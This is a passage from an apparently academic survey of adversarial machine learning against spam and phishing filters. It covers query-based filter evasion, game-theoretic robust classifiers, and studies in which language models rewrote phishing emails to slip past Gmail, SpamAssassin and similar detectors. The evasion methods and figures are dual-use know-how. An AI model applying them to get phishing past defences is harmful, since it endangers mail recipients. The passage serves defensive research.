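A word is either in a message or not, so a spammer can't vary it gradually, as a line search requires. This makes the problem harder, and deciding whether a given word can ever change the filter's verdict is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight changes the verdict only in a message whose score is almost exactly at the threshold, and finding such a message amounts to finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total.

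Lowd and Meek avoid this by not trying to learn all the weights. Their algorithm starts from a message that passes and lists how it differs from the ideal one. It then undoes a change, or replaces two changes with a single new one, whenever the message would still pass. Each step reduces the number of changes by 1, and the algorithm stops when no such step is left.

If all changes are weighted equally, the algorithm never makes more than twice the minimum number. Suppose it stopped with more than twice as many changes as the smallest disguise. Let R be the drop in score still needed after the changes the two disguises share. The smallest disguise supplies at least R with its m other changes, so the best of these supplies at least R/m. The algorithm's disguise has more than 2m other changes, and it falls short of R if any one of them is missing. So any 2m of them together supply less than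 R, and the weakest pair among them supplies less than R/m. Replacing that pair with the best change from the smallest disguise would have kept the message below the threshold, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

It can still stop too early. Suppose the spammer has to remove 10 points and has a disguise of three words worth 4, 4 and 2. All three words are needed, and replacing any two of them with one word worth 5 brings the total to at most 9. It therefore stops at three words, even though two words worth 5 each would have been enough.

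To test the algorithm, Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was naive Bayes and the other was a maximum entropy model, better known today as logistic regression. The filters used almost 290,000 features, of which the spammer could change only words from a given list. Both thresholds allowed 10% false alarms, partly because the volunteers' labels were unreliable. Each row below covers 1,000 runs, without those in which the search could not get started:

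| Words the spammer may change | Filter | Median changes | Median queries | Most queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 dictionary words | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 dictionary words | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 common words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 random words | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
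| 1,000 random words | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the searches came within 17% of the minimum cost, and none ended more than 50% above it. These results are rather better than the guaranteed factor of two, but the searches took many queries to disguise a single message.

### One word list for all the spam

A spammer with millions of messages to send would rather find a list of helpful words once and reuse it. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, also from 2005, measured how long such a list has to be to get half of the blocked spam through:

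| How the spammer picks words | Naive Bayes: words needed | Naive Bayes: queries | Maximum entropy: words needed | Maximum entropy: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 112 | 0 | 149 | 0 |
| First helpful words found by probing | 59 | 3,083 | 20 | 4,262 |
| Best words found by probing | 29 | 61,982 | 9 | 68,987 |

The best result without feedback, in the first row, came from adding words that are much more common in ordinary English than in spam. Random dictionary words made messages look *more* like spam because many spammers were already adding them, and common words worked only in lists of roughly 850 to 2,100 words. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) concluded from the study that adding random or common words is ineffective against naive Bayes. That is fair for those two methods, but a spammer could succeed without feedback by comparing word frequencies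 in ordinary English and spam.

The maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes on ordinary mail at the same false alarm rate, but it was much easier to beat by probing because it gave a few words very large weights. When Lowd and Meek retrained it to discourage large weights, the spammer needed 60% to 100% more words, but naive Bayes was still harder to beat.

Frequent retraining was the only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective. Before retraining, the word lists found by probing reduced the amount of spam blocked by 63% to 87% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. After retraining on disguised spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack. But the spammer in this test never gets to probe the retrained filter and respond. Lowd and Meek write that they "assume (and hope!)" that filters can be retrained faster than spammers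 find new words.

### Filters with curved boundaries

Many detectors don't have a straight boundary. An anomaly detector, for example, may learn what normal traffic looks like and pass everything inside a sphere around that traffic. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010), in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*, extended the theory to any detector whose passed or flagged region is convex. A region is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Both regions are convex for a linear filter.

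Suppose the flagged region is convex and the cost is linear, as before. The inputs with cost at most C form a diamond around the attacker's ideal input, or the equivalent shape in more dimensions. With D features, this shape has 2D corners, each of which differs from the ideal input in only one feature. If the detector flags every corner, it also flags everything inside the shape, because the flagged region is convex, so the attacker's minimum cost is above C. If it passes any corner, the attacker has an input that gets through at cost C. Testing the corners therefore tells the attacker whether the minimum cost is above C, and the attacker can narrow it down by binary search on C.

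With 1,000 features, a minimum cost known to be between 1 and 1,000, and a tolerance of 10%, the search takes at most 14,000 queries, in seven rounds of up to 2,000 each. Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than there are features, which is 1,000 in this example. A refined version of their search gets closer to this limit and needs fewer queries than Lowd and Meek's method against a linear filter.

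Mapping the boundary of a general convex region takes a number of queries exponential in the number of features. The attacker avoids this because the search needs only one good point, so keeping the rest of the boundary secret gives the defender little protection.

When the *passed* region is convex, as with the sphere, checking corners isn't enough, because the diamond may touch the sphere in the middle of a face. Nelson and colleagues have a randomised method for this case that still needs only polynomially many queries. The number of queries also depends on how cost is measured, and can become exponential if the flagged region is convex and cost is straight-line distance.

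### What gets in the way of probing

These results assume free and unlimited queries, immediate and truthful answers, a filter that doesn't change, and features the attacker can set at will. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions may not hold in every real setting, and study them as the worst case. They also ignore secrecy, although a stream of near-copies of one advertisement would reveal what the sender is doing.

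The number of queries worth sending to a filter depends on how many mailboxes it protects. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 queries reasonable for getting 10 million messages past a filter, but suggest that even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. A large provider is therefore the most rewarding to probe, though it is presumably also the best placed to notice the probing.

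Feedback can be missing or misleading. A test account shows the spammer how the provider treats mail to that account, but the provider may treat mail differently for someone whose filter has learned from years of correspondence. According to the news site 150sec, spammers got feedback from real recipients by putting a tiny remote image in each message, which the recipient's mail program fetched when the message was opened. Mail programs that block remote images remove that signal. In the table of word lists, a spammer without feedback needs about four times as many words against naive Bayes as a spammer with feedback, and about seventeen times as many against the maximum entropy filter.

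Giving wrong answers on purpose helps less than one might expect. If the filter errs at random with a fixed probability, the spammer can repeat each query and take the majority answer. Lowd and Meek point out that the defender meanwhile pays for the random errors on real mail. (A detector that returned a score with each answer would be easier still to probe, and attackers on biometric systems use match scores in this way.)

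The spammer also has limited time. At 5,000 messages a day, the median search over dictionary words against naive Bayes would take 52 days, and the filter would probably have changed long before then. Lowd and Meek left open, among other questions, whether knowledge of a filter remains useful as the filter changes.

### Features that a new wording does not change

The most serious obstacle is that deployed filters use much more than words. In the Hotmail experiment, 16% of the runs against naive Bayes and 28% of those against the maximum entropy filter could not start the search, because features outside the message body had already determined the verdict and swapping words in the body never changed it. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could probably get round this by changing the subject line and a few other guessable properties.

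SpamAssassin, a widely used open-source filter, adds up points from many tests, one of which is a naive Bayes text classifier. Rspamd, another open-source filter, has historically used only Bayes to classify text (Rspamd, 2024). Its other checks cover things like the sending server and the links in the message.

Large mail providers now require bulk senders to authenticate their mail. In February 2024, Google began requiring anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses to use three standards. SPF lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. DKIM adds a cryptographic signature from the domain. DMARC lets the domain owner specify what the receiving provider should do if neither check confirms the domain in the address shown to the reader. Google also told these senders to keep the share of their mail that recipients report as spam below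 0.3%. Yahoo introduced similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed for Outlook.com in 2025.

Authentication ties a message to a domain, so that complaints can be counted against that domain. It doesn't show that the message is legitimate, since a spammer can register a domain and sign everything sent from it. But once that domain has a bad record, the spammer needs a new one, which starts with no good record.

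Nelson and colleagues assign an infinite cost to a feature that the attacker must leave unchanged and a cost of zero to one that the attacker doesn't mind changing. Ordinary words have a low cost, and a sender's reputation has a high one. If the features with prohibitive costs are enough to get a message flagged, the minimal adversarial cost is also prohibitive, however many queries the spammer sends.

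Providers' headline figures are little guide to how hard their filters are to evade. *An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) repeats a detection rate of 99.9% for Google's filters. This is an average over all the spam that arrives, most of which may be crude, so a filter could achieve it even if a careful spammer could get through easily.

Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) report in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that spammers attacking deployed filters tend to disguise their wording rather than poison the training data.

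Some of the old tricks may have stopped working. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) used a current version of SpamAssassin to score 386 phishing messages, which impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Invisible text, words split by formatting code and look-alike letters had no statistically significant association with the score, and some other irregularities seem to have raised it. The study covers only one filter at one point in time, and its sample may have been too small to detect small effects.

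### Text rewritten by language models

A language model can reword a whole message and keep its meaning, which neither padding nor swapping synonyms does well. Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, had GPT-4o rewrite phishing messages from a public collection and ran both versions through several filters. The model could change only the subject and the body. In one version it had just an instruction, and in the other it also had three worked examples. These are the shares of 600 phishing messages that each filter caught:

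| Filter | Original | Rewritten from an instruction | Rewritten with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 98.2% | 93.2% | 80.5% |
| Proofpoint | 98.7% | 92.3% | 84.2% |
| SpamAssassin | 96.0% | 90.8% | 77.5% |
| Naive Bayes | 94.5% | 86.3% | 69.7% |

(The paper's own detection rates are slightly different, because its columns for correctly classified phishing and correctly classified legitimate mail appear to have been swapped. The percentages here come from its counts of missed messages.)

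Gmail's misses rose from 11 to 117. On a second collection of 400 advance-fee frauds, they rose from 4 to 49 with the instruction alone, and adding the examples produced only two more misses. The spammer in these tests sends no queries, so the comparable case is the first row of the word-list table, where evasion took more than 100 added words.

However, Gmail also flagged 27 of 600 legitimate messages (4.5%), a rate few users would tolerate. The researchers sent old messages from their own accounts, so Gmail classified them without the history that real senders have.

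In *SoK*, a survey with its own benchmark, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested ten phishing detectors without retraining them. They scored each with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines misses and false alarms into a single number, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Nine of the ten scored lower on text from language models than on human writing. SpamAssassin fell from 0.45 to 0.31, Rspamd from 0.21 to 0.19, and SecureNet, the best of the ten on human writing, from 0.78 to 0.53. The tenth, Email Agent, rose from 0.22 to 0.27. However, the human and machine texts came from different collections, so part of the drop may be due to other differences between those collections.

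A second test by Chen and colleagues, which compared three ways of rewriting the same 1,600 phishing messages, removes that doubt. The rewriting method significantly affected what the detectors caught. SecureNet scored 0.74 when the rewriting mostly swapped synonyms and 0.46 when the language model could rephrase freely. SpamAssassin showed the opposite pattern, scoring 0.23 on synonyms and 0.42 on free rewriting. A spammer who doesn't know which filter is in use therefore can't be sure which kind of rewriting to choose.

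The choice of language model also mattered. SecureNet caught only 7.4% of the phishing that a DeepSeek model wrote, while a detector based on XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, caught 87.8%. But both scored about 0.20 on the combined measure, so the XGBoost detector must also have flagged a great deal of legitimate mail. Chen and colleagues warn against concluding from their results that phishing from language models is uniformly harder to detect.

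Tests on large providers disagree even more. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* describes a test of 63 phishing messages written by GPT-4o. Teesside University, where the study was done, reports that Yahoo blocked 90% of them, Gmail 14% and Outlook 4%. The test did not include human-written messages sent in the same way, so it can't show how much the language model affected these results. Gmail caught about 80% of the hardest messages in the other study, compared with 14% of the messages in this one. A gap that wide suggests that the result depends heavily on things other than wording, such as the sending account and whether the links lead anywhere harmful.

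Automated attacks that use queries do more damage to classifiers that use only text. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (2025), one such attack changed an average of 5% to 20% of the words and lowered the accuracy of five classifiers from 47–89% to 8–27%. Attacks in these tests took roughly 120 to 330 queries per message, far fewer than the thousands in Lowd and Meek's work. But attacks of this type usually rely on the classifier's confidence score after each change, which mail providers don't show to senders.

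### Cheaper words, same sender

Language models have lowered the cost of changing a message. Afane and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which models wrote personalised messages for more than 600 British members of parliament at a fraction of a cent each. Dalvi's disguise calculation and Lowd and Meek's factor-two guarantee both assume that the spammer's costs add up word by word. That assumption no longer holds, because a language model costs about the same to run whether it changes five words or all of them.

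Lowd and Meek's model penalizes a change to a message partly for the effort it takes, but mainly for making the message less persuasive. Adding a hundred irrelevant words to the end of an advertisement surely makes it less persuasive, but fluent rewriting may not. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Ability to Automate*, Heiding and colleagues (2026) sent phishing messages to human subjects. They found that 54% clicked on a link in fully automated messages, the same share as for messages by human experts, compared with 12% for control messages. The messages were not disguised to get past a filter, so the result shows only that machine-written text need not be less persuasive.

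If changing ordinary words has almost no cost, the minimum cost is close to zero whenever the filter would pass some other wording of the same request from the same sender. The sender's reputation and the link remain hard to change, as does the request itself, because a phishing message must eventually ask for something. Even so, the request can be toned down. In tests by Chen and colleagues, the freely rewritten messages that got past the two best detectors mentioned logins and accounts less often than those that were caught, by more than 35 percentage points, although the purpose of the messages had not changed.

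Defenders can use language models as well. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, detected 97.25% of the phishing in their larger collection with no false alarms. *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid* (2025) lists several benchmarks in which general-purpose models matched or beat classifiers trained for the task. Rewriting the messages still made these models miss more phishing. In the experiment by Afane and colleagues, GPT-4's misses on 400 phishing messages rose from 5 to 47, and Gemini's from 11 to 124. Training on rewritten text helped the older methods, as it had in 2005. A support vector machine, another linear classifier, gained almost 13 percentage points and reached 94.4% accuracy on rewritten messages, though the attacker again had no chance to respond to the retraining.

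Reading a message with a language model also takes computing power from the defender, so the penalty for measuring features in Dalvi's model, negligible for counting words, starts to matter. When Rspamd added a plugin for GPT models in 2024, its developers judged that the hardware demands made it impractical to scan all mail this way. A provider with this constraint has to choose which messages to check with the language model, and spammers can still probe the less demanding filters that make the selection.

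## Training a classifier that expects a reply, and who moves first

Dalvi's spam game has too many possible filters for us to solve for an equilibrium. The problem is smaller if the defender's strategy is just a list of weights, w, for a linear filter. The filter gives message x the score w·x and flags it if the score is positive. A small change in the weights makes a small change in the score, so both players can use calculus to look for their best moves.

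Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, call this a prediction game. The attacker's move is to turn each training message xᵢ into xᵢ′, which represents how mail will have changed by the time the filter is in use. Each player tries to minimise a cost:

Defender: Σ cᵢ L_D(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + ρ_D · ½‖w‖²

Attacker: Σ dᵢ L_A(w·xᵢ′, yᵢ) + ρ_A · (1/n) Σ ½‖xᵢ′ − xᵢ‖²

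Here yᵢ is the true class of message i, n is the number of messages, and cᵢ and dᵢ measure how much that message matters to each player. L_D penalises scores on the wrong side of the boundary. L_A penalises high scores whatever the true class, because the "attacker" in this model is all senders, honest and dishonest, and they all want their messages delivered. The defender's last term discourages large weights, which tend to fit chance patterns in the training mail. The attacker's last term penalises altering messages.

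The two costs conflict, but they aren't exact opposites. Making the spammer work harder does nothing for the defender by itself.

### Three solutions to one game

In a simple example, a filter uses one feature, the number of exclamation marks per 100 words, and gives it weight w. Legitimate mail has none and spam has 6, but the spammer can cut that to any number x′ between 0 and 6. The defender's loss is −wx′ + ½w² and the spammer's is wx′ + ½(x′ − 6)², where a negative loss is a gain.

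A defender who ignores the spammer's reply picks w = 6 and expects a cost of −18. The spammer then removes every exclamation mark, which raises the cost to +18.

The minimax solution assumes that the spammer wants to harm the defender as much as possible. For any positive weight, the most harmful message has no exclamation marks, so the defender incurs the penalty on the weight and gains nothing from it. The safest choice is therefore w = 0, which means ignoring the feature.

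In the Nash version of the game, the players move at the same time and each pursues their own interest. The spammer's best response to a weight w is x′ = 6 − w, and the defender's best response to x′ is w = x′. Both equations hold only at the equilibrium, where w = 3 and x′ = 3.

In the Stackelberg solution, the defender chooses the weight w first, and the spammer sees it before replying. The defender substitutes the spammer's reply, 6 − w, into its own cost function, which becomes 1.5w² − 6w and is lowest at w = 2.

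| Defender's approach | Weight | Exclamation marks left | Defender's cost | Spammer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the spammer | 6 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| Minimax | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Nash | 3 | 3 | −4.5 | 13.5 |
| Stackelberg | 2 | 4 | −6 | 10 |

The lighter Stackelberg weight gives the spammer less reason to change the message, and both players do better than at the Nash equilibrium. If the spammer has only one best reply, a defender who moves first never does worse than at a Nash equilibrium without randomising, because the defender can always commit to the Nash weight. Moving first hurt the defender in the earlier game of text and images because that game has no such equilibrium.

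But if the spammer can't see the filter and plays the Nash move, x′ = 3, a weight of 2 gives the defender a loss of −4, slightly worse than the −4.5 from a weight of 3. So the choice of model depends on what the attacker can find out. Brückner and colleagues consider full knowledge a pessimistic assumption, since mail providers don't publish their filters. It is less pessimistic when spammers can learn about a filter by probing it, as in the attacks Lowd and Meek studied.

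### When there is exactly one equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues prove that the game has at least one equilibrium under three conditions. The losses must be convex and smooth (twice continuously differentiable). The penalties on weights and alterations must be strongly convex, meaning they curve upwards everywhere by at least some fixed amount. Each player's set of possible moves must be closed, bounded and convex, so that any point between two allowed moves is also allowed. Each player then has exactly one best response to any move by the other, and that response changes continuously with the move.

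A plain count of errors fails the test because it jumps at the threshold. The paper therefore uses two smooth substitutes, which give Nash versions of logistic regression and the support vector machine (SVM).

A game can have several equilibria, so knowing that one exists isn't enough. Suppose honest newsletters start at 0 on a scale from chatty (−10) to formal (+10) and can move anywhere on it, and the filter can give formality any weight from −10 to 10. Both sides want newsletters to get a low score, wx′, so let the filter's cost be wx′ + ¼w² and the senders' cost be wx′ + ¼x′². In one equilibrium, the filter penalises formality (w = 10), newsletters are chatty (x′ = −10), and each side's cost is −75. In another, the filter rewards formality (w = −10), newsletters are formal (x′ = 10), and the costs are the same. But if the filter follows the first equilibrium and the senders follow the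 second, newsletters score 100 and each side's cost is 125. Widening the ranges can make the cost of such a mismatch arbitrarily large.

To rule this out, Brückner and colleagues add further conditions. The two losses must have the same curvature at every score, and changing styles or weights must be costly enough. For Nash logistic regression with all messages weighted equally, it is sufficient that ρ_D × ρ_A is at least 1. In the newsletter example the product is ¼, and raising it above 1 would leave only the equilibrium at w = 0 and x′ = 0. The rule has a practical side: if attackers can alter mail cheaply, so that ρ_A is small, the defender has to penalise large weights more heavily. (A more technical condition limits how the cost of altering one message may depend on changes to the others.)

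*Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (Brückner and Scheffer, 2009) had already stated conditions for a unique equilibrium, but Kanzow found a flaw in the proof. The proof took a matrix that describes how each player's incentives change with both players' moves and split it into a sum of two parts. It showed that the eigenvalues of each part had positive real parts, and concluded that the whole matrix had the property needed for uniqueness. This doesn't follow, because adding two such matrices can produce a negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 4) and (0, 1) and the matrix with rows (1, 0) and (4, 1) both have only the eigenvalue 1, but their sum has eigenvalues 6 and −2. The 2012 proof relies instead on positive definiteness, a stronger property that carries over to sums.

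The new conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In tests on e-mail, runs from different starting points still reached the same equilibrium when the product of the penalties was a quarter of the required minimum. When the product was even smaller, some runs failed to converge or moved toward different equilibria.

### How the Nash filters did on later mail

Brückner and colleagues tested the filters on four collections, each sorted by date: 169,612 messages from an e-mail provider, 128,117 from mailing lists with spam added, 108,178 from the researchers' own mail, and 75,496 from TREC 2007, a public benchmark. They trained each filter 20 times on 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the oldest mail, then tested it on 20 successive batches of later mail. The comparison included ordinary logistic regression, an ordinary SVM, and a worst-case SVM designed for a spammer who deletes up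 to 25 words per message in whatever way hurts the filter most.

The score was the F-measure, which combines the share of spam caught with the share of flagged mail that really is spam. These are the statistically significant wins and losses over the 80 batches:

| Filter | Against ordinary SVM | Against logistic regression | Against worst-case SVM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash logistic regression | 57 wins, 8 losses | 59 wins, 5 losses | 57 wins, 5 losses |
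| Nash SVM | 65 wins, 2 losses | 71 wins, 2 losses | 57 wins, 3 losses |
| Worst-case SVM | 20 wins, 30 losses | 29 wins, 19 losses | – |

The worst-case SVM did worse than an SVM that doesn't model spammers at all, which is consistent with the criticism that minimax is too pessimistic. The Nash filters gained little on TREC 2007, where the mail had little time to change because the dataset covers only about three months.

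None of these spammers were replying to the filters in the test, however. The later mail shows how spam evolved against whatever filters were in use at the time, so the wins may owe as much to general resistance to drift as to game theory. A second experiment simulated a reply by altering the messages as the Nash equilibrium prescribes. On the provider's mail, the F-measure of ordinary logistic regression fell from 0.957 to 0.912, while the Nash version scored 0.924 on unaltered mail and 0.925 on altered mail. Without an attack, the Nash version therefore scored 0.033 below the ordinary filter, a little less than the 0.045 that the ordinary filter lost when attacked.

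The altered messages look fairly sensible. In the equilibrium for Nash logistic regression on the provider's mail, each spam message gains about 23 words and loses 31, while each legitimate message has fewer than two words changed. The model has no explicit rule against changing legitimate mail, but there is little to gain from doing so because its senders and the filter's operator both want it delivered.

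Choosing ρ_A, the attacker's penalty for altering messages, is harder. Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate it by tuning the filter on more recent mail, but changing ρ_A had almost no effect on results for that mail, although it did matter on the later test mail. They fixed one value for each type of filter instead. A defender who uses the method also has to guess ρ_A.

Training also took up to 150 times as long as it did for the ordinary filters. The advantage shrank as the training set grew towards 3,200 messages, which is far fewer than a large mail provider has.

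### The attacker's reply as a constraint

Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, solve the version in which the attacker sees the filter. It takes the form

minimise over w: the defender's cost at (w, x′)

subject to: x′ minimises the attacker's cost, given w

This is bilevel optimisation, in which the solution to one optimisation problem is a constraint on another. Each time the defender considers new weights, it must solve the attacker's problem again. The general problem is NP-hard even when every objective and constraint is linear.

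Brückner and Scheffer found a special case that is much easier. If altering a message costs the square of the distance moved, and the attacker can move anywhere in the feature space, the best reply has the form

xᵢ′ = xᵢ + τᵢw

The attacker moves each message in a straight line against the weights (τᵢ is negative), because that lowers the score most for a given distance. The attacker stops where the benefit of a slightly lower score no longer outweighs the penalty for moving further. The attacker's problem thus reduces to one number, τᵢ, and one equation for each message. In the example with exclamation marks, the reply 6 − w has this form, with τ = −1. Standard software can handle the resulting problem, though it may find only a local optimum.

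When the attacker's loss equals the score, the Stackelberg filter is equivalent to a known method, an SVM with unequal margins. An ordinary SVM tries to keep every training message on the correct side of the boundary, with a score at least 1 away from it. The Stackelberg filter instead requires a margin of 1 + κ for spam and 1 − κ for innocent mail, where κ grows as messages become easier to alter. The larger margin for spam allows for the changes the spammer will make.

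On the same four collections, the best Stackelberg filter beat an ordinary SVM in 69 batches and lost in 6. Against Nash logistic regression, it won only 16 and lost 14. A worst-case SVM lost to the Nash filter 40 to 6. This variant easily beat the ordinary SVM, unlike the one in the 2012 tests. On this evidence, giving the spammer realistic motives matters much more than deciding who moves first. That may be partly because the real spammers in the data had seen none of these filters.

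### What if the attacker is indifferent?

The attacker may have several best replies. Suppose two rewordings take the spammer equal effort and both reach the inbox, but one leaves the message just below the threshold and the other far below it. The spammer doesn't care which to send, but the defender's training loss is larger for the second, so the defender has to make an assumption about which one the spammer will send.

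When several replies are equally good for the attacker, an optimistic model assumes the attacker picks the one that is best for the defender, and a pessimistic model assumes the attacker picks the worst. Optimistic problems are usually easier to solve, but a spammer has no reason to help the defender. Brückner and Scheffer formally use the pessimistic model, though in their special case the attacker has only one best reply in feature space, so ties never arise.

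In *Classification under strategic adversary manipulation using pessimistic bilevel optimisation* (2024), Benfield and colleagues dropped the requirement that the adversary have a single best reply to a classifier. Benfield, Vuong and Zemkoho (2025) did the same in *Countering adversarial evasion in regression analysis* for models that predict a number, such as the price of a house. A seller who wants a particular valuation can usually get it through many combinations of false details, so several replies are equally good. The 2025 paper also limits how far the false record may stray from the truth. Without a limit, every seller would make false claims that a surveyor would notice, such as that the house is next to the station.

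The tests used data on 4,898 wines and 414 houses, with attackers altering some of the test records. Prediction error was lowest when the model trained against only one or two alterable records and required them to stay very similar to the originals. With many more alterable records, the error rose to roughly that of ordinary regression, so preparing for too strong an attacker can remove the whole benefit. The attacks targeted an initial set of weights rather than the finished model, so this is a weak test of a method designed for attackers who see the model.

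### Nobody can delete a third of a word

All these methods let features vary continuously, but many spam filters record only whether a word is present. If a message is 1 point above the threshold and "free" is worth 3 points, the best continuous reply may be to remove a third of the word. Brückner and colleagues admit that their conditions are restrictive for such features. They argue that allowing the imaginary spammer these partial changes makes the filter more defensive than necessary, but less defensive than a worst-case filter.

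*Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains* (Li and Vorobeychik, 2018) formulates the Stackelberg game in which spammers change whole words as a mixed-integer linear program, where some variables can take any value and others must be 0 or 1. For each spammer, 0-or-1 variables select one altered message from a list, and constraints ensure that this message is the spammer's best option against the classifier's chosen weights.

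A complete list of attacks would contain every possible message, so the method starts with only a few. It finds the best weights against the current list, uses an extension of Lowd and Meek's search to compute the best attacks on those weights, adds them to the list, and repeats until it finds no new attacks. To reduce computation further, it groups the original spam into 100 clusters and treats each as one spammer. Even so, it can handle only dozens of features.

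Their alternative is repeated retraining, which works with thousands of features and any learning algorithm:

1. Train a filter.
2. Work out how each spam message would evade it.
3. Add the evasive versions to the training data and keep everything already there.
4. Repeat until no new versions appear.

In their experiments this took between 5 and 20 rounds. When the process stops, the training data already contains every spammer's best reply to the final filter. The training loss includes the loss from those replies and from older ones, so it is guaranteed to be at least as large as the loss the spammers would cause.

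The guarantee fails if the defender discards old attacks, as in Dalvi's repeated game. It also requires the defender to compute the spammer's best reply exactly. Li and Vorobeychik usually have to approximate that reply, and a real spammer might find a better one.

The integer program clearly outperformed both an ordinary SVM and Brückner and Scheffer's Stackelberg filters against simulated spammers who could change their messages only to a limited extent. The new filter had an advantage because it was trained against the same model of spammer behaviour used in the simulation, but the retraining method also performed well when the researchers changed that behaviour.

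### What disclosure costs

A defender who moves first reveals information to the attacker. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) measure how much this harms the defender of an image classifier. They ran nine attacks using 181 models, some of which were hardened, meaning that their makers had tried to protect them against tiny, deliberate changes to an image. The attacker has no access to the target model and prepares each altered image on a substitute, or surrogate. Each side chooses between a plain model and a hardened one.

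Attackers did better, on average, when their surrogate was the same type as the defender's model, plain or hardened. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, plain targets misclassified 77% of images prepared on plain surrogates and 21% to 28% of those prepared on hardened ones. Hardened targets misclassified 15% of images prepared on plain surrogates and 19% to 21% of those prepared on hardened ones. ImageNet, with larger pictures in 1,000 classes, showed the same pattern. Earlier evaluations had used only plain surrogates, which made hardened models look safer than they are.

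These are the error rates for one of the stronger attacks, VNI-FGSM:

| Attacker's surrogate | CIFAR-10, plain target | CIFAR-10, hardened target | ImageNet, plain target | ImageNet, hardened target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 85.55% | 15.68% | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Hardened | 29.82% | 29.47% | 34.84% | 36.41% |

On CIFAR-10, hardening is a dominant strategy for the defender, meaning it is better whatever the attacker does, though only barely when the attacker uses a hardened surrogate. The attacker's best response is to use a hardened surrogate too, so the equilibrium is pure, with neither side randomising. The defender loses nothing by announcing that it will harden, because the attacker could have worked that out anyway.

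On ImageNet, the defender does best with a plain model against a hardened surrogate and a hardened model against a plain one, while the attacker does best by matching the defender's choice. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed. The defender uses a plain model 21.5% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%. A defender who must announce one model does best with the hardened one, which gives an error rate of 36.41%. Disclosure therefore raises the error rate by 0.34 percentage points.

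With five of the other attacks, the equilibrium on CIFAR-10 is mixed too. Disclosure hurt the defender in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and dataset, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. If the attacker can also choose among the nine attacks, disclosure doesn't hurt the defender on CIFAR-10 but lowers the defender's result by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

These amounts are small compared with the effect of hardening itself. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that defenders with more options to hide could gain more from secrecy, but they didn't test this. Their transparent defender must also reveal which model is in use. Publishing only the probability would leave the defender no worse off, as in the game of text and images.

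On ImageNet, the defender mixes plain and hardened models, giving up some protection for better accuracy on unaltered images. When the attacker uses a hardened surrogate, the attack adds 10.6 points to the error rate of plain models and only 8.1 points to that of hardened models. But plain models start out about 4 points more accurate on unaltered images, which more than makes up for the 2.5-point difference.

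### Attackers who don't optimise

Each solution so far assumes something about how the attacker will behave, and the defender can lose out if the attacker reacts either less or more than assumed. Suppose the spammer in the game with exclamation marks changes nothing. The defender's cost is then −13.5 with the Nash weight of 3 and −10 with the Stackelberg weight of 2, while the naive weight of 6 would have achieved −18. If an overcautious spammer removes all six marks, the Nash and Stackelberg weights give costs of 4.5 and 2, although the defender expected gains.

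Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, call these two failures over-defence and under-defence. They work on strategic classification, which studies Stackelberg games between a decision-maker and people who adjust what they report to get a favourable decision. The standard model assumes that people adjust their reports exactly when the expected benefit exceeds the cost. Suppose a lender would normally accept scores of 60 or more but raises the bar to 65, expecting applicants to inflate their scores by 5. An honest applicant with a score of 62 is then rejected because the lender wrongly assumes the score is inflated.

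Lv and colleagues replace the rational applicant with one based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices. People weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, so some don't make changes that would benefit them. They judge outcomes against a personal reference point, and someone who feels far from acceptance may not try. People also give small probabilities too much weight, which can lead them to change too much or too little.

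On a spam dataset, a classifier trained for rational opponents was 83.9% accurate against rational behaviour and 78.4% accurate against biased behaviour. The classifier that allowed for biases scored 82.9% and 89.3%. But the researchers simulated the behaviour, using the same kinds of bias they had built into their classifier. The result shows that knowing how opponents behave helps, but it does not show whether spammers behave like this.

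This literature may not describe spammers well, because most of its examples are applicants for loans, jobs or university places, who make a few decisions with a lot at stake. A spammer who sends millions of messages can keep whatever wording works and drop the rest, without estimating any probabilities. This trial and error may bring the spammer close to the best response, or the spammer may stop at the first wording that is good enough.

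Applicants, unlike criminals, may also respond to a classifier in ways the defender wants. Some game the system, but many are honest, and some respond to a lending rule by paying off their debts. Some researchers in strategic classification therefore look for rules that encourage real improvement, a goal that makes little sense for a spam filter.

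## Why the detector may need to randomise

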